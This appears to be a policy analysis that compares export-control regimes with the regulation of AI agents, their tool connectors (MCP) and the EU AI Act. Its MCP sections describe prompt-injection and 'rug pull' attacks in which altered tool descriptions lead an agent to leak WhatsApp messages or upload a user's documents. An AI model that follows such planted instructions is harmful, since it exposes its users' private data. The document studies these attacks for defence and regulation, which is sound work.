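Companies have made similar commitments in their safety frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, testers try to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model, using the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, testers add scaffolding so that they assess the systems others are likely to build with the model. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy accounts for the scaffolding and further training that a realistic attacker could add.

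OpenAI applied its framework to a model and tools together in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The product combined web research, a browser the model could operate and a terminal for running code. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, its label for systems that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and turned on the safeguards for that level. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the agent could give a novice such help.

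The tools were probably not the main reason for the rating. OpenAI had warned in February 2025 that its models were close to this level, and in June that it expected upcoming ones to reach it. In August, three weeks after releasing the agent, it gave the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5. So the models seem to have been approaching this level anyway, and the new tools may have brought the decision forward by only a few weeks. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5 could also search the web. Running one model through the same biology tests with and without its tools would isolate their effect better.

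The main advantage of testing an agent with strong tools is that one test can replace many. If adding a tool never makes an agent safer, as Spera's model assumes, an agent that is safe with all its tools is also safe with fewer of them and needs no separate tests for those cases. The drawback, as for the buyer who leaves three slots empty, is that a customer who wants only a chat window may face restrictions meant for an agent with a browser and a terminal.

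Most of the objections to the four-slot rule apply here too, and some are stronger. Anyone can count the slots in a computer, but there is no fixed limit on how many tools a customer can connect to a model through MCP. Choosing "the strongest plausible tools" therefore requires a judgement about the future, and two testers could reasonably choose different sets and reach different ratings. Stein also found that public tools are multiplying fast, so a set that was strong at release may soon look weak. Agents can also pass work to one another, much as computers in a cluster do, so testing one agent alone would miss what a group could achieve.

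These tests also look for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The office assistant that leaks its user's mail needs no unusual ability, only a mailbox and a browser, so a model could pass every biology test and still be unsafe with those tools. Export officials dealt with later upgrades partly by restricting sellers who knew that a part would take a computer past the limit. An agent's upgrades come from tool makers, who seldom know whether a tool will take an agent past a limit.

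## Controls on the interface: encryption plug-ins and agent tool connectors

In the 1990s the US government generally refused export licences for software that could not encrypt anything itself but had an interface made for adding encryption. People in the field called such software "crypto with a hole". Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and until 1996 the State Department controlled it as a munition, under the same regulations as tanks and warplanes.

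The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains the reasoning. An applications programming interface (API) is a fixed boundary through which one piece of software requests a service from another. An email program, for example, can use a mail API to fetch messages from any server that follows the same standard. With a cryptographic API, a program requests that a file be encrypted, and a separate module encrypts it.

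A program with such an interface but no module had no cryptographic function, and the munitions list did not specifically include it. Officials refused licences anyway because, if US companies exported many programs that shared one interface, users abroad could add strong encryption to all of them with a single module sold by a foreign company or posted on the internet. US law could do little about a module written abroad, so officials controlled the American programs it would plug into.

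The council also said that companies wanted the interface because keeping the encryption in a separate module let them update the main program without waiting for the export review that built-in encryption required.

Some sockets were much harder to control. Microsoft's object linking and embedding (OLE) let users add many kinds of modules, including ones for compressing or encrypting files. The council thought that regulation might prevent the widespread use of sockets made for encryption, but that it would be difficult to keep a general-purpose socket from spreading. It added that OLE might be a poor way to add encryption, because Microsoft had not designed it for security.

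### How Microsoft kept Windows exportable

Microsoft wanted an encryption interface in Windows that other companies could use. According to Microsoft's documentation for developers, an interface open to any module would have made the whole operating system ineligible for export from the United States or Canada. Its solution was to let Windows load only modules that Microsoft had signed:

1. A program that needed encryption called CryptoAPI, a set of functions in Windows. The program needed no encryption code of its own.
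2. Windows passed the request to a separate module, called a cryptographic service provider. Microsoft supplied a basic one, and other companies could write more.
3. A company with a new module had to get a digital signature from Microsoft. Only the holder of Microsoft's private key could produce this code, and it would stop matching if anyone altered the module.
4. When a program tried to load the module, Windows checked the signature with a public key stored in the system. If the check failed, the module did not load.

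This separated the module's export controls from those on Windows. A company selling a strong module had to follow the export rules for it, while Windows and the programs that ran on it could be sold abroad without the module. The State Department transferred Windows NT, with the interface and Microsoft's basic module, to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction. Microsoft could then export it everywhere except to embargoed countries and restricted buyers.

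The design also gave Microsoft control over who could supply encryption for Windows. In *Tales from the crypto*, an early 1996 Route Fifty column, Charles Kelly of the National Science Foundation pointed out that people could not load a module they had written for their own computer without the operating-system company's approval. Kelly warned that the company might start charging for signatures or refuse to sign its competitors' modules.

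Microsoft called US export restrictions "a very effective deterrent" to strong encryption in mass-market software, both in the US and abroad. Most vendors had little reason to develop strong encryption even for American customers, because the rules closed nearly all foreign markets to them. Microsoft was complaining about the rules, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate how well they worked, though it might have exaggerated the harm to its business.

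### Which hooks counted

Developers without Microsoft's lawyers had trouble finding out what the rules covered. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Proposed Extensions to TLS for OpenPGP* (1997), one developer recalled that the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly told the National Center for Supercomputing Applications that the "hooks" for encryption in its early web server were illegal. The centre removed them and passed the advice to the group behind Apache, another early web server, which did the same. When someone later challenged the advice, the government seemed to deny having given it. The story is second-hand, and the developer had looked into it without reaching a firm conclusion, but the Apache group was unwilling to take the risk.

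Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, traced the control to the Commerce Control List, whose entry for encryption software also covered software "specially designed or modified" to use it. A program written to call PKCS#11, a standard interface for encryption libraries, would therefore count as encryption software even if it contained no encryption code. A program that used a general interface presumably would not, even if some of the libraries it could call performed encryption.

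A general interface can become an encryption socket without anyone intending it. The Apache developers were planning a feature to let modules process data entering and leaving the server. They wanted it for compression, among other things, but it would also let someone add encryption without changing the server's code. Another participant in the exchange doubted that the rules could reach such interfaces, since hundreds of existing products had them. He also suspected that the government preferred to leave the matter unclear because uncertainty discouraged companies more than a clear rule could.

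As with clusters of computers, the export control made it more laborious to add encryption to Apache but did not prevent it. The developer who told the story had made a separate version with encryption, Apache-SSL, and had hoped that hooks would make it easier to keep up with new releases. Once the hooks were removed, adding encryption still meant modifying the server's code.

### From 1996 to the current rules

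In 1996 the Clinton administration moved encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's regulations but kept the control on sockets for encryption plug-ins. Mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits, and later 56, could then be exported fairly freely after a technical review. A 56-bit key is much harder to guess than a 40-bit one because it has about 65,000 times as many possible values.

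The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) relaxed the controls more broadly. It let companies export products with an "open cryptographic interface", the official name for crypto with a hole, without individual licences to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia. Exports elsewhere still needed a licence, except to subsidiaries of US companies for internal use. The bureau also let US companies sign foreign modules so that the modules would work with US products, and it did not review the modules.

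The bureau's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) explains that a manufacturer could close an interface with digital signatures, static binding (building the module into the program) or some other proprietary lock. If a product contained "dormant" encryption that the manufacturer could activate later, the bureau controlled it as an encryption product from the start. This is similar to the proposal to rate a computer as if all its processor slots were full, except that the dormant encryption was already in the product.

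The distinction between open and closed interfaces still applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security now defines an open cryptographic interface as a mechanism designed to let a customer or someone else insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. Signing counts as help, so Microsoft's design would be closed. An interface that supports only a fixed set of algorithms and key lengths is also closed. The definition excludes general interfaces, which accept add-ons of any kind and contain no encryption themselves.

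According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, encryption items by default need a licence for every country except Canada, but most qualify for an exception. The bureau's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* lets a company ship a product with an open interface to a list of favoured countries as soon as it has requested an official classification. Selling such a product to most other buyers still requires a licence.

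### MCP is a general-purpose socket

MCP resembles OLE much more than CryptoAPI, because the same connector can give an agent a calendar, a weather service or a tool that pays invoices. If a government copied the rule on open cryptographic interfaces along with its exemption for general interfaces, the rule would not cover MCP. Without the exemption, it would cover a very large amount of harmless software.

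The exemption may also have been safer for encryption than it would be for agents. OLE was possibly too insecure for serious encryption, so buyers who had to use it might have got a worse product. MCP's designers built it to work with any tool, so a dangerous tool would work through it as well as a harmless one.

There are narrower ways to control the connector:

- A registry is a catalogue from which agents or their deployers can find MCP servers. Its operator can set conditions for being listed.
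- With signed tools, the agent's software checks who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it, much as Windows checked encryption modules.
- An approved-connector list names the servers that a company's agents may use.
- A fresh check compares a tool with the version that someone approved, and asks for approval again if it has changed.

Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) proposed a registry, signed code and user approval of tools for Windows 11. To be listed in the registry, a server would need signed code, a verified package identity and security testing, and its maker would have to declare the privileges it needed. Its tool definitions could not change while it was running. Users would approve each pairing of an application and a tool, and all traffic would pass through a Windows program that could enforce the rules and keep records. Microsoft had signed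 modules in the 1990s to satisfy export officials, but this time it wanted to be able to trace a bad tool to its publisher and revoke it.

The plan was slow to reach ordinary users. Microsoft warned in May 2025 that the first preview might not enforce every requirement. Origin's *ODR* (2026), a security company's analysis, found that the registry was in public preview in March 2026 but still available only in test versions of Windows.

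The official MCP registry, which is separate from Microsoft's, has much weaker conditions. Anyone can publish a server there, and it largely lacks signing and automated malware review. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353 of them for known patterns of weakness. The scan found no tool descriptions with openly malicious instructions for the model, although it could have missed disguised ones. After a correction for false alarms, about 7.6% of the servers had a serious weakness, most commonly exposure to the network without proper authentication. Screening the servers in a registry would therefore probably catch far more security mistakes than deliberate attacks at present.

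### Changes after approval

A list of approved connectors works only if the connectors stay the same after approval. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide for organisations that use the protocol, warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without further approval. Users may not be told about the change. According to the protocol's documentation, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so enforcement depends on the software that people build around it.

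The guide describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on WhatsApp. Their malicious server showed a harmless tool description when the user installed it, then, after its second use, switched to one that manipulated the agent into leaking messages through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. A list of approved names would not have caught the switch. Such a list can also fail when two tools share a name, because many MCP clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, cannot distinguish between them.

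Security researchers call a change like this a "rug pull". *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading them, while keeping its old name and version number. Clients typically do not fetch and check a tool's full definition again after approval, so the paper proposes signed definitions with version numbers. The following spring, *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, reported that clients still did not alert users to changed definitions. In June 2026, according to DZone, Microsoft's security team warned that an attack could succeed through a tool whose description had changed after it was reviewed and approved.

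Most changes are probably innocent, but there are many of them. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, and found that 40.6% had silently changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these had rewritten their descriptions, which could be as minor as correcting a spelling. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2% of those compared) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a move from a takeover.

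Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found less change than Kraishan did. About 11.9% of registry entries changed in some way within 30 days, and only 3.3% had their description changed. The figures differ partly because Bharti followed every entry for a month, while Kraishan looked at up to eleven months of history and only at servers with several versions.

Bharti tested whether auditors could save time by rechecking only the servers that change most often. Rechecking the top 5% would catch only about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions later changed, and about a tenth of all such servers, since many were new and had no history. Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description (a short code computed from the text), checking again whenever the hash changes, and occasionally sweeping the whole registry.

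Reviewing only changed descriptions looks manageable. At the rates Bharti measured, a company using 20 typical servers would see one about every three and a half weeks. If any change to a registry entry triggered a review, the company would have one every three or four days, and staff might start approving changes without reading them.

US encryption rules require a company to get a new classification if it changes a product's encryption algorithms, but not if it patches or renames the product. An agent's deployer could likewise require new approval when a server moves to another host or requests more access, and allow smaller changes without it. Changes to the wording of a tool's description are harder to exempt, because the model reads the description and may follow any instructions in it.

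The registry also keeps no copy of the tool definitions that the model reads, which come directly from the server. Its own descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters. To detect changes, a client would have to store and compare the definitions itself. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for a program that sits between agents and servers, includes a check for changes in the format of a tool's inputs.

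A tool's behaviour can change even if its definition does not. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools changed their behaviour while every recorded version number stayed the same, so a client that accepted only a particular version would have missed the changes. But testing behaviour can produce false alarms. Another tool, which lists the folders it can open, gave a new answer only because the researchers' computer had changed.

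When Windows checked an encryption module's signature, it checked the same code it ran. But many MCP servers run on someone else's machine, where the operator can replace the program behind the connector at any time. A signature on the tool's definition would show that the description was authentic, but not that the remote program still matched it.

### The cost of control, and the ways around it

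The main argument for controlling the connector is that one checkpoint can cover many tools. A company can log calls there and block a server that turns out to be dangerous, without each tool maker's cooperation. The NSA recommends keeping approved servers in an internal registry, running them locally where possible, and giving them the strictest available code review. These measures take some staff time, but they don't stop anyone else from using MCP.

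A legal ban on unsigned connectors would have greater drawbacks. A hobbyist who wrote a home calendar tool would need someone's signature, and might need a new one for each honest improvement. Whoever issued the signatures would have the power Kelly worried about in 1996, including the power to keep out competitors. If the law covered only "dangerous" connectors without defining the term well, cautious developers might remove useful features, as the Apache group did.

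Such a ban would be easy to avoid. MCP is an open standard, so anyone can write a client that ignores signatures. A developer can also connect a model to a service without MCP, and an agent that can run code may be able to write its own connection. Windows was a better checkpoint in the 1990s because one company controlled the software that loaded the modules.

How much this matters depends on whom the control is meant to stop. Export officials were worried about users who wanted strong encryption and would look for a way to get it. A company that deploys an office assistant usually wants to know if a tool has changed, and has no reason to bypass its own check. Connector controls are therefore much better suited to protecting willing deployers than to restraining unwilling ones, and a requirement that clients warn users about changed tools would be easier to justify than a licence for the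 connector interface. Such a requirement would not reduce combination risk, because a mailbox tool and a browser could together leak a user's mail even if both were signed, approved and unchanged.

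## When a controlled part goes into a larger product

A commercial airliner may contain a type of sensor that is also used to guide missiles. Export law includes rules that classify a product by a part it contains, by that part's share of the product's price, or by the product's purpose. Regulators must choose among the same approaches when someone connects a new tool to an AI agent. Under the EU's AI Act, the agent's class depends mostly on its purpose.

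### The see-through rule and a $2,000 chip

The strictest rule is the see-through rule in US arms regulations, which keeps a part on the State Department's munitions list controlled inside a larger product, even a civilian one. Under the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), listed articles "remain subject to this subchapter following incorporation or integration" into an unlisted item, unless the regulations specifically provide otherwise. The department already held this position in 2020, when Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* reported its guidance that the controls do not "disappear" in such cases. According to the *Jurisdictional Policy Document*, an older paper on the arms rules, an item gets its status at manufacture and keeps it through any later use, civil or military, unless the government rules otherwise.

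The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006) describes the best-known case. The QRS-11 gyrochip was an inch across, weighed two ounces and cost less than $2,000. It helped guide the Maverick missile, and in 1993 the State Department determined that it had significant military utility, so exporting it required a licence. Boeing's commercial jets carried the same chip in their flight boxes. From 2000 to 2003 the company exported 94 of these jets without licences, including 19 to China, where US law barred all exports of munitions-list items. Boeing's lawyers had advised that the State Department had no jurisdiction, and the company continued even after the department told it to stop.

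Boeing executives argued that an enemy who wanted the chip had easier ways to get one than buying a $60 million jet and taking the flight box apart. In January 2004 the government more or less accepted this argument. It kept the chip on the munitions list but treated it as a commercial item once a manufacturer had built it into a commercial jet's flight box. Boeing still paid $15 million in 2006 to settle charges over the earlier exports and over false statements to the department, and had to accept an outside compliance officer for two years.

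The exemption was narrow. Export Law Blog noted that it applied to chips in a commercial aircraft's standby navigation system, and that a later amendment allowing wider use in civil aircraft still didn't quite solve the problem. Some other munitions-list parts also have exemptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis & Direct Product Rules* explains that these parts fall under the Commerce Department's regulations once they are an integral part of a product that Commerce controls.

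The see-through rule gives a product at least the class of its most tightly controlled part. For the chip in the jet, this overstated the danger, because the chip was harder to get at there than in a box on a shelf. The rule can also understate the danger, which is the worse mistake for combination risk. If none of the parts is listed, the rule adds no controls, however dangerous the parts are together.

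### Counting by value

For foreign-made products, the Commerce Department uses price. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls outside its regulations if controlled US content makes up no more than a set share of the product's value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets this share at 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily restricted ones, such as Iran and Cuba. The exporter works it out:

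share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished product × 100

Both values are fair market prices. A US part counts as controlled only if it would need a licence if sent to the same destination by itself. It must also be essential to the product, customarily sold with it and shipped with it.

Suppose a German company makes a vacuum unit containing a 626D pressure gauge, the $1,260 American gauge that needs a licence to go to China. The table shows three versions of the unit and whether the US regulations would apply to each under this rule.

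| Version | Price | US gauges | Share | To China | To Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge | $6,000 | $1,260 | 21.0% | No | Yes |
| Two gauges | $7,260 | $2,520 | 34.7% | Yes | Yes |
| One gauge and $7,000 of German electronics | $13,000 | $1,260 | 9.7% | No | No |

The electronics in the last version bring the gauge's share of the unit's price below even the 10% line, although the gauge would be just as useful to a centrifuge plant. (Other US rules could still block the sale to Iran.) By the same measure, Boeing's chip made up about 0.003% of a jet's price.

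The thresholds also give foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts. If the maker of the two-gauge unit bought one gauge from a supplier outside the United States at the same price, the controlled share would fall to 17.4% and the maker could ship the unit to China without a US licence. An American company would lose a sale, and the unit would work as well as before. It's harder to establish how often manufacturers do this.

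For the goods that worry officials most, the permitted share is 0%, so the de minimis rule works as a see-through rule, and any controlled US content brings the whole product under US export controls. These goods include certain chipmaking machines, and computers above a set Adjusted Peak Performance that contain controlled US chips and are going to certain countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, the share for military parts on Commerce's own list is also 0% if the product is going to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and mostly 25% elsewhere.

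Neither version helps much with combinations. The exporter counts a part as controlled based on what it is and where it is going, and must ignore controls that depend on the user or the use. If an American pump would need a licence only because the buyer runs a weapons programme, its value doesn't count towards the controlled share, so that share would be zero even for a foreign system built entirely from such pumps.

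### The principal element

EU officials have to use their judgement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which replaced the EU's dual-use list in November 2025, has a general note on unlisted goods that contain listed components. Under the note, exporting such goods should not defeat the controls when the components are "the principal element of the goods" and someone could feasibly remove them or use them for other purposes. To decide whether a component is the principal element, officials weigh quantity, value, technological know-how and any special circumstances.

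An airliner with one gyrochip would pass easily. A metal frame holding four controlled gauges and a cheap power supply probably would not, since a buyer could throw away the frame and keep the gauges. The one-gauge vacuum unit is less clear. The gauge accounts for only a fifth of the price but might contain most of the know-how, so two national authorities could reasonably disagree.

The note avoids the worst results of both American rules. Officials can disregard a trivial chip, and a seller can't avoid controls on a gauge simply by combining it with expensive electronics. But officials still have to start from a listed component, and they mainly consider whether someone could remove it from the product. A cluster of thirty unlisted desktop computers has no listed component. Its combined computing power also exists only while the computers are connected, so whether a buyer could remove one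 is irrelevant.

The EU list is stricter about encryption. Exporters must assess an encryption function even when it is only a component or feature of another product.

### Parts made for a controlled product

Control lists can also reach a part through the product it goes into. It would be hopeless to list every valve and bracket in a fighter aircraft, so many entries cover any part "specially designed" for a listed item. *Specially designed*, in the eCFR, gives the test for the munitions list. It first catches a part that is for use in or with a defence article, or whose development gave it the properties responsible for a controlled level of performance. It then releases the part if any one of these applies:

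- The government has already ruled that the part belongs under the Commerce Department's regulations.
- It is a fastener, washer, spring, wire or similar small item.
- It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part in an unlisted product that is or was in production.
- Its developer knew that it would go into both listed and unlisted products.
- Its developer made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

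To use either of the last two releases, the maker needs documents from the time of development.

Commerce has nearly the same test for its own list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) gives the example of a fuel pump from a lightly controlled civil aircraft. If a manufacturer reshapes the pump only to fit it inside a military aircraft, it is still equivalent to the civil pump and qualifies for release, but if the manufacturer also changes the fuel flow, the pump no longer qualifies. Even a part first developed for a military aircraft can qualify for this release once an ordinary product in production uses it.

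These releases mostly apply to ordinary parts, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep bolts out of the licensing system. But an ordinary part can still be essential to a weapon. GAO reported in 2012 that terrorists in Iraq and Afghanistan had used simple, commonly available electronic switches in improvised bombs. A test based on what engineers intended also does little to account for a buyer who combines their products in a way they never considered.

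### The reform of 2013

The current "specially designed" tests came from a reform that the Obama administration announced in 2010. The administration wanted to move less sensitive items from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which has lighter rules, so that officials could concentrate on the most important items. In April 2013 the State Department revised the aircraft part of the munitions list, added a category for gas turbine engines and defined "specially designed". Commerce issued a companion rule with its own new definition, which took effect that October.

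The new definitions use objective criteria where possible. For example, officials released particular small parts by name rather than all "insignificant" parts, because people would disagree about what was insignificant. This approach also made the procedure longer. An exporter may have to apply the test to one part three times, once for the munitions list and twice for different sections of Commerce's list, and a part that does not meet the definition under State's rules may still meet it under Commerce's.

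GAO's audit came before the changes, so it contains only forecasts of their effects. The agencies expected Commerce to receive between 16,000 and 30,000 more licence applications. Commerce had processed 21,660 in 2010, so even the lower figure would have raised its workload by about three-quarters. Commerce had not worked out how many more inspections abroad it would need. Some officials also worried about losing the information gained from reviewing sales in advance.

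GAO's inspection data are more directly relevant to combinations. From 2008 to 2010, Commerce checked what had happened to some US goods after export. In 13 countries and territories through which goods are often shipped elsewhere, about 94% of the unfavourable findings concerned goods that had left the United States without a licence. Officials chose which shipments to inspect, so the figure doesn't measure how often unlicensed exports are misused. But it suggests that much of the misuse they found involved goods that had passed a list-based licence check.

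### The class of an agent

A see-through rule for agents would give the whole office assistant the class of its most dangerous tool. With all five tools, the assistant would have a high class because of the payment tool. But before that tool was added, a reviewer might well have given both the mailbox and the browser a low class. The assistant would then have had a low class when it first became able to leak its user's mail.

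Price is an even less useful measure, because many tools are free, and a free tool makes up 0% of any product's value. The releases for specially designed parts would exempt browsers and code interpreters because their developers made them for general use, even though these tools can do the widest range of things. Regulators could instead give an agent the same class as its model, but then connecting a tool wouldn't change the agent's class.

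An agent's purpose, at least, belongs to the whole agent. Most duties under the EU's AI Act depend on that purpose (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The European Commission holds that the Act already covers agents. In its guidance for companies, it states that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model and is an AI system because it will usually have some kind of interface.

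Most of the Act's obligations for systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and the voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable models includes testing with tools.

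A general-purpose agent has no single intended use, and lawyers disagreed about whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class by describing its product as something else. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if those documents indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

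This is a little like rating a computer as if all its processor slots were full, because the class depends on what customers could foreseeably do with the system. Unlike a computer maker, though, a provider can lower its product's class by rewriting the documents consistently, without removing anything from the product.

### Adding a tool under the AI Act

Suppose a university buys an office assistant whose provider has limited it to correspondence and scheduling. The university then connects it to the admissions records and has it rank applicants. The new use falls under access to education, so the assistant becomes a high-risk system. Under Article 25 of the Act, as amended in 2026 by the Digital Omnibus, the university becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties.

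The original provider must then give the university technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, and allow enough access to test it. But these duties do not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system into a high-risk one, so providers have a reason to put such a sentence in every contract. If one did, the university would be responsible for a system it did not build, with no right under Article 25 to the information it needs.

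In this example, the new purpose triggered the rule. The tool only reads a database, and the university could have triggered the same rule without any new tool by pasting applications into the chat window.

Suppose the university connects a browser to an assistant that already reads email. This makes the mail leak from the earlier example possible, but the assistant is still for correspondence and scheduling, and its class stays the same.

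Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Connecting tools uses no training compute, so a company could connect any number of them without reaching the threshold. Training a model to use a new tool well does use compute, but it would normally take far less than a third of the original amount.

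| Change to the assistant | New high-risk purpose? | Over a third of training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a browser to a mail reader | No | No |
| Connecting admissions records to rank applicants | Yes | No |
| Retraining the model with half its original compute | Not by itself | Yes |

Duties can also shift after a "substantial modification" of a system. This looks like the most natural place in the Act to deal with new tools, since letting an assistant that could only read email make payments is a substantial change in the ordinary sense of the word. But most of the obligations apply only to high-risk systems, so there would be few duties to shift for an ordinary office assistant. Someone would also have to decide which new tools count as substantial modifications, and the browser sounds less serious than the payment tool, even though the browser made the leak possible.

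### What critics say, and when the rules apply

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act makes three assumptions that fit agents poorly: that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible have distinct roles. Since a model provider cannot foresee every set of tools and every environment, they conclude that someone must keep reassessing the agent while it is in use.

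One example suggests that an agent's purpose and tools together do not determine how it will behave. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's offices, and a later version, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better than the first. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These were single trials with trivial losses. Still, the system had the same purpose in both places, so classifying it by purpose would have put it in the same class both times.

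They also criticise the standards that high-risk systems must meet. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, with no single correct decision. For agents with many tools, a more promising requirement in the same article is that high-risk systems be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. A regulator could read this as a duty to examine how an agent's tools work together, though it would protect only users of systems already in the high-risk class.

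The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but in June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to delay them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A university that connects its assistant to the admissions records in December 2026 therefore has about a year, possibly longer, before it must meet them.

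## Catch-all rules: licences triggered by knowledge or by notice

A pressure gauge that appears on no control list can still need an export licence if its buyer runs a uranium enrichment plant, because catch-all controls require a licence for unlisted items based on their intended use or user. Thresholds and incorporation rules depend on an item's features, so they can miss a dangerous set of ordinary parts. A catch-all control depends instead on what the buyer plans to do, so it can cover every pump, cable and computer that goes into a weapons plant, but only if somebody learns of the plan before the goods leave.

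### Iraq's ordinary imports

By the 1970s the United States had one of the broadest export control systems in the world, but weapons makers could still buy common goods that needed no licence. Nilsson (2000), in *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech for the Commerce Department, says that officials responded in the early 1980s with catch-all controls on goods meant for nuclear uses. Before and during the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In the early 1990s the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative extended the catch-all approach to those weapons.

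The initiative also suited a government that was freeing trade after the Cold War. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By 2000 more than 95% of US exports were unlisted EAR99 goods. Officials could not have reviewed all those sales, so they made exporters responsible for picking out the suspicious ones.

### When the exporter knows

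The US catch-all rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. The nuclear rule, section 744.2, can apply to the MKS 750C, the cheaper pressure gauge that is not on the control list. Its text, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* in the eCFR, exempts exports to certain countries. For all others, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations if it knows that someone will use the item "directly or indirectly" in one of these activities:

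- work on nuclear explosives, from research to maintenance
- work on reactors, fuel plants and similar facilities that international inspectors do not cover
- work on certain sensitive facilities, inspected or not, including plants that separate isotopes.

Because uranium enrichment is a way of separating isotopes, a manufacturer that knows a 750C gauge is going to an enrichment plant in China needs a licence. It could send the same gauge to a Chinese chip factory without one. The licence requirement applies even if the gauge is not dangerous by itself, and regardless of what share of the plant it makes up.

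Similar rules cover missiles, some drones, and chemical and biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) also includes one for nuclear propulsion at sea.

In US export rules, knowledge means awareness that a fact is true or highly probable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an exporter who deliberately avoids learning how a buyer will use an item also counts as knowing if the use turns out to be forbidden. The nuclear rule once read "know or have reason to know". According to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's copy of the rule, shortening this to "know" did not reduce anyone's duties.

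Exporters are supposed to look for warning signs, which the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "red flags" and lists in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. They include:

- The customer is reluctant to explain what the product is for.
- The product does not suit the customer's business. Nilsson's example was a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer.
- The customer offers cash for an expensive item that companies usually buy on credit.
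- The customer knows little about the product but wants it anyway.
- The customer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The order gives a freight company as the final destination.

An exporter that notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. If there are no red flags, it can generally accept what the customer says without investigating further. But it may not tell its sales staff to stop asking questions so that no bad answers reach the company.

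Another rule, section 744.6, bars Americans and American companies from knowingly supporting foreign weapons programmes of these kinds, even if no US goods are involved. "Support" includes arranging a shipment or performing a service. CSET argues that an American who used an AI model to help develop a biological weapon would already be breaking this rule, even if the model was foreign or freely available. However, the catch-all rules do not apply to activity that takes place entirely within the United States and involves no foreigners.

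### When the government gives notice

An exporter in Massachusetts may be unable to discover that a trading company in Dubai buys for a missile factory, but an intelligence agency might. An is-informed letter is a US government notice telling one company that a named export now needs a licence. Under the nuclear rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security can send one when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the item in a forbidden activity or divert it to one. This standard is lower than the one for exporters, because a risk can be unacceptable without being highly probable.

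The bureau can give notice orally, but must follow it with a signed letter within two working days. It can also inform all exporters at once by amending the regulations. An exporter that knows about a forbidden use needs a licence whether or not it has received a letter.

Industry asked for this system. When the rules came in, exporters complained that they did not know which users and uses worried the government. Officials from several agencies then set up a process for telling them. An exporter could write to ask about a particular customer, and Commerce published the names of some buyers of concern.

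An exporter that needs a licence under these rules applies for it in the usual way. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State normally review the application too. In a nuclear case, the factors they consider include whether the item suits its stated use, its significance for nuclear purposes, and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchases. So the letter does not ban the sale, although CSET expects the government would probably refuse a licence in a case such as an AI model for a missile programme.

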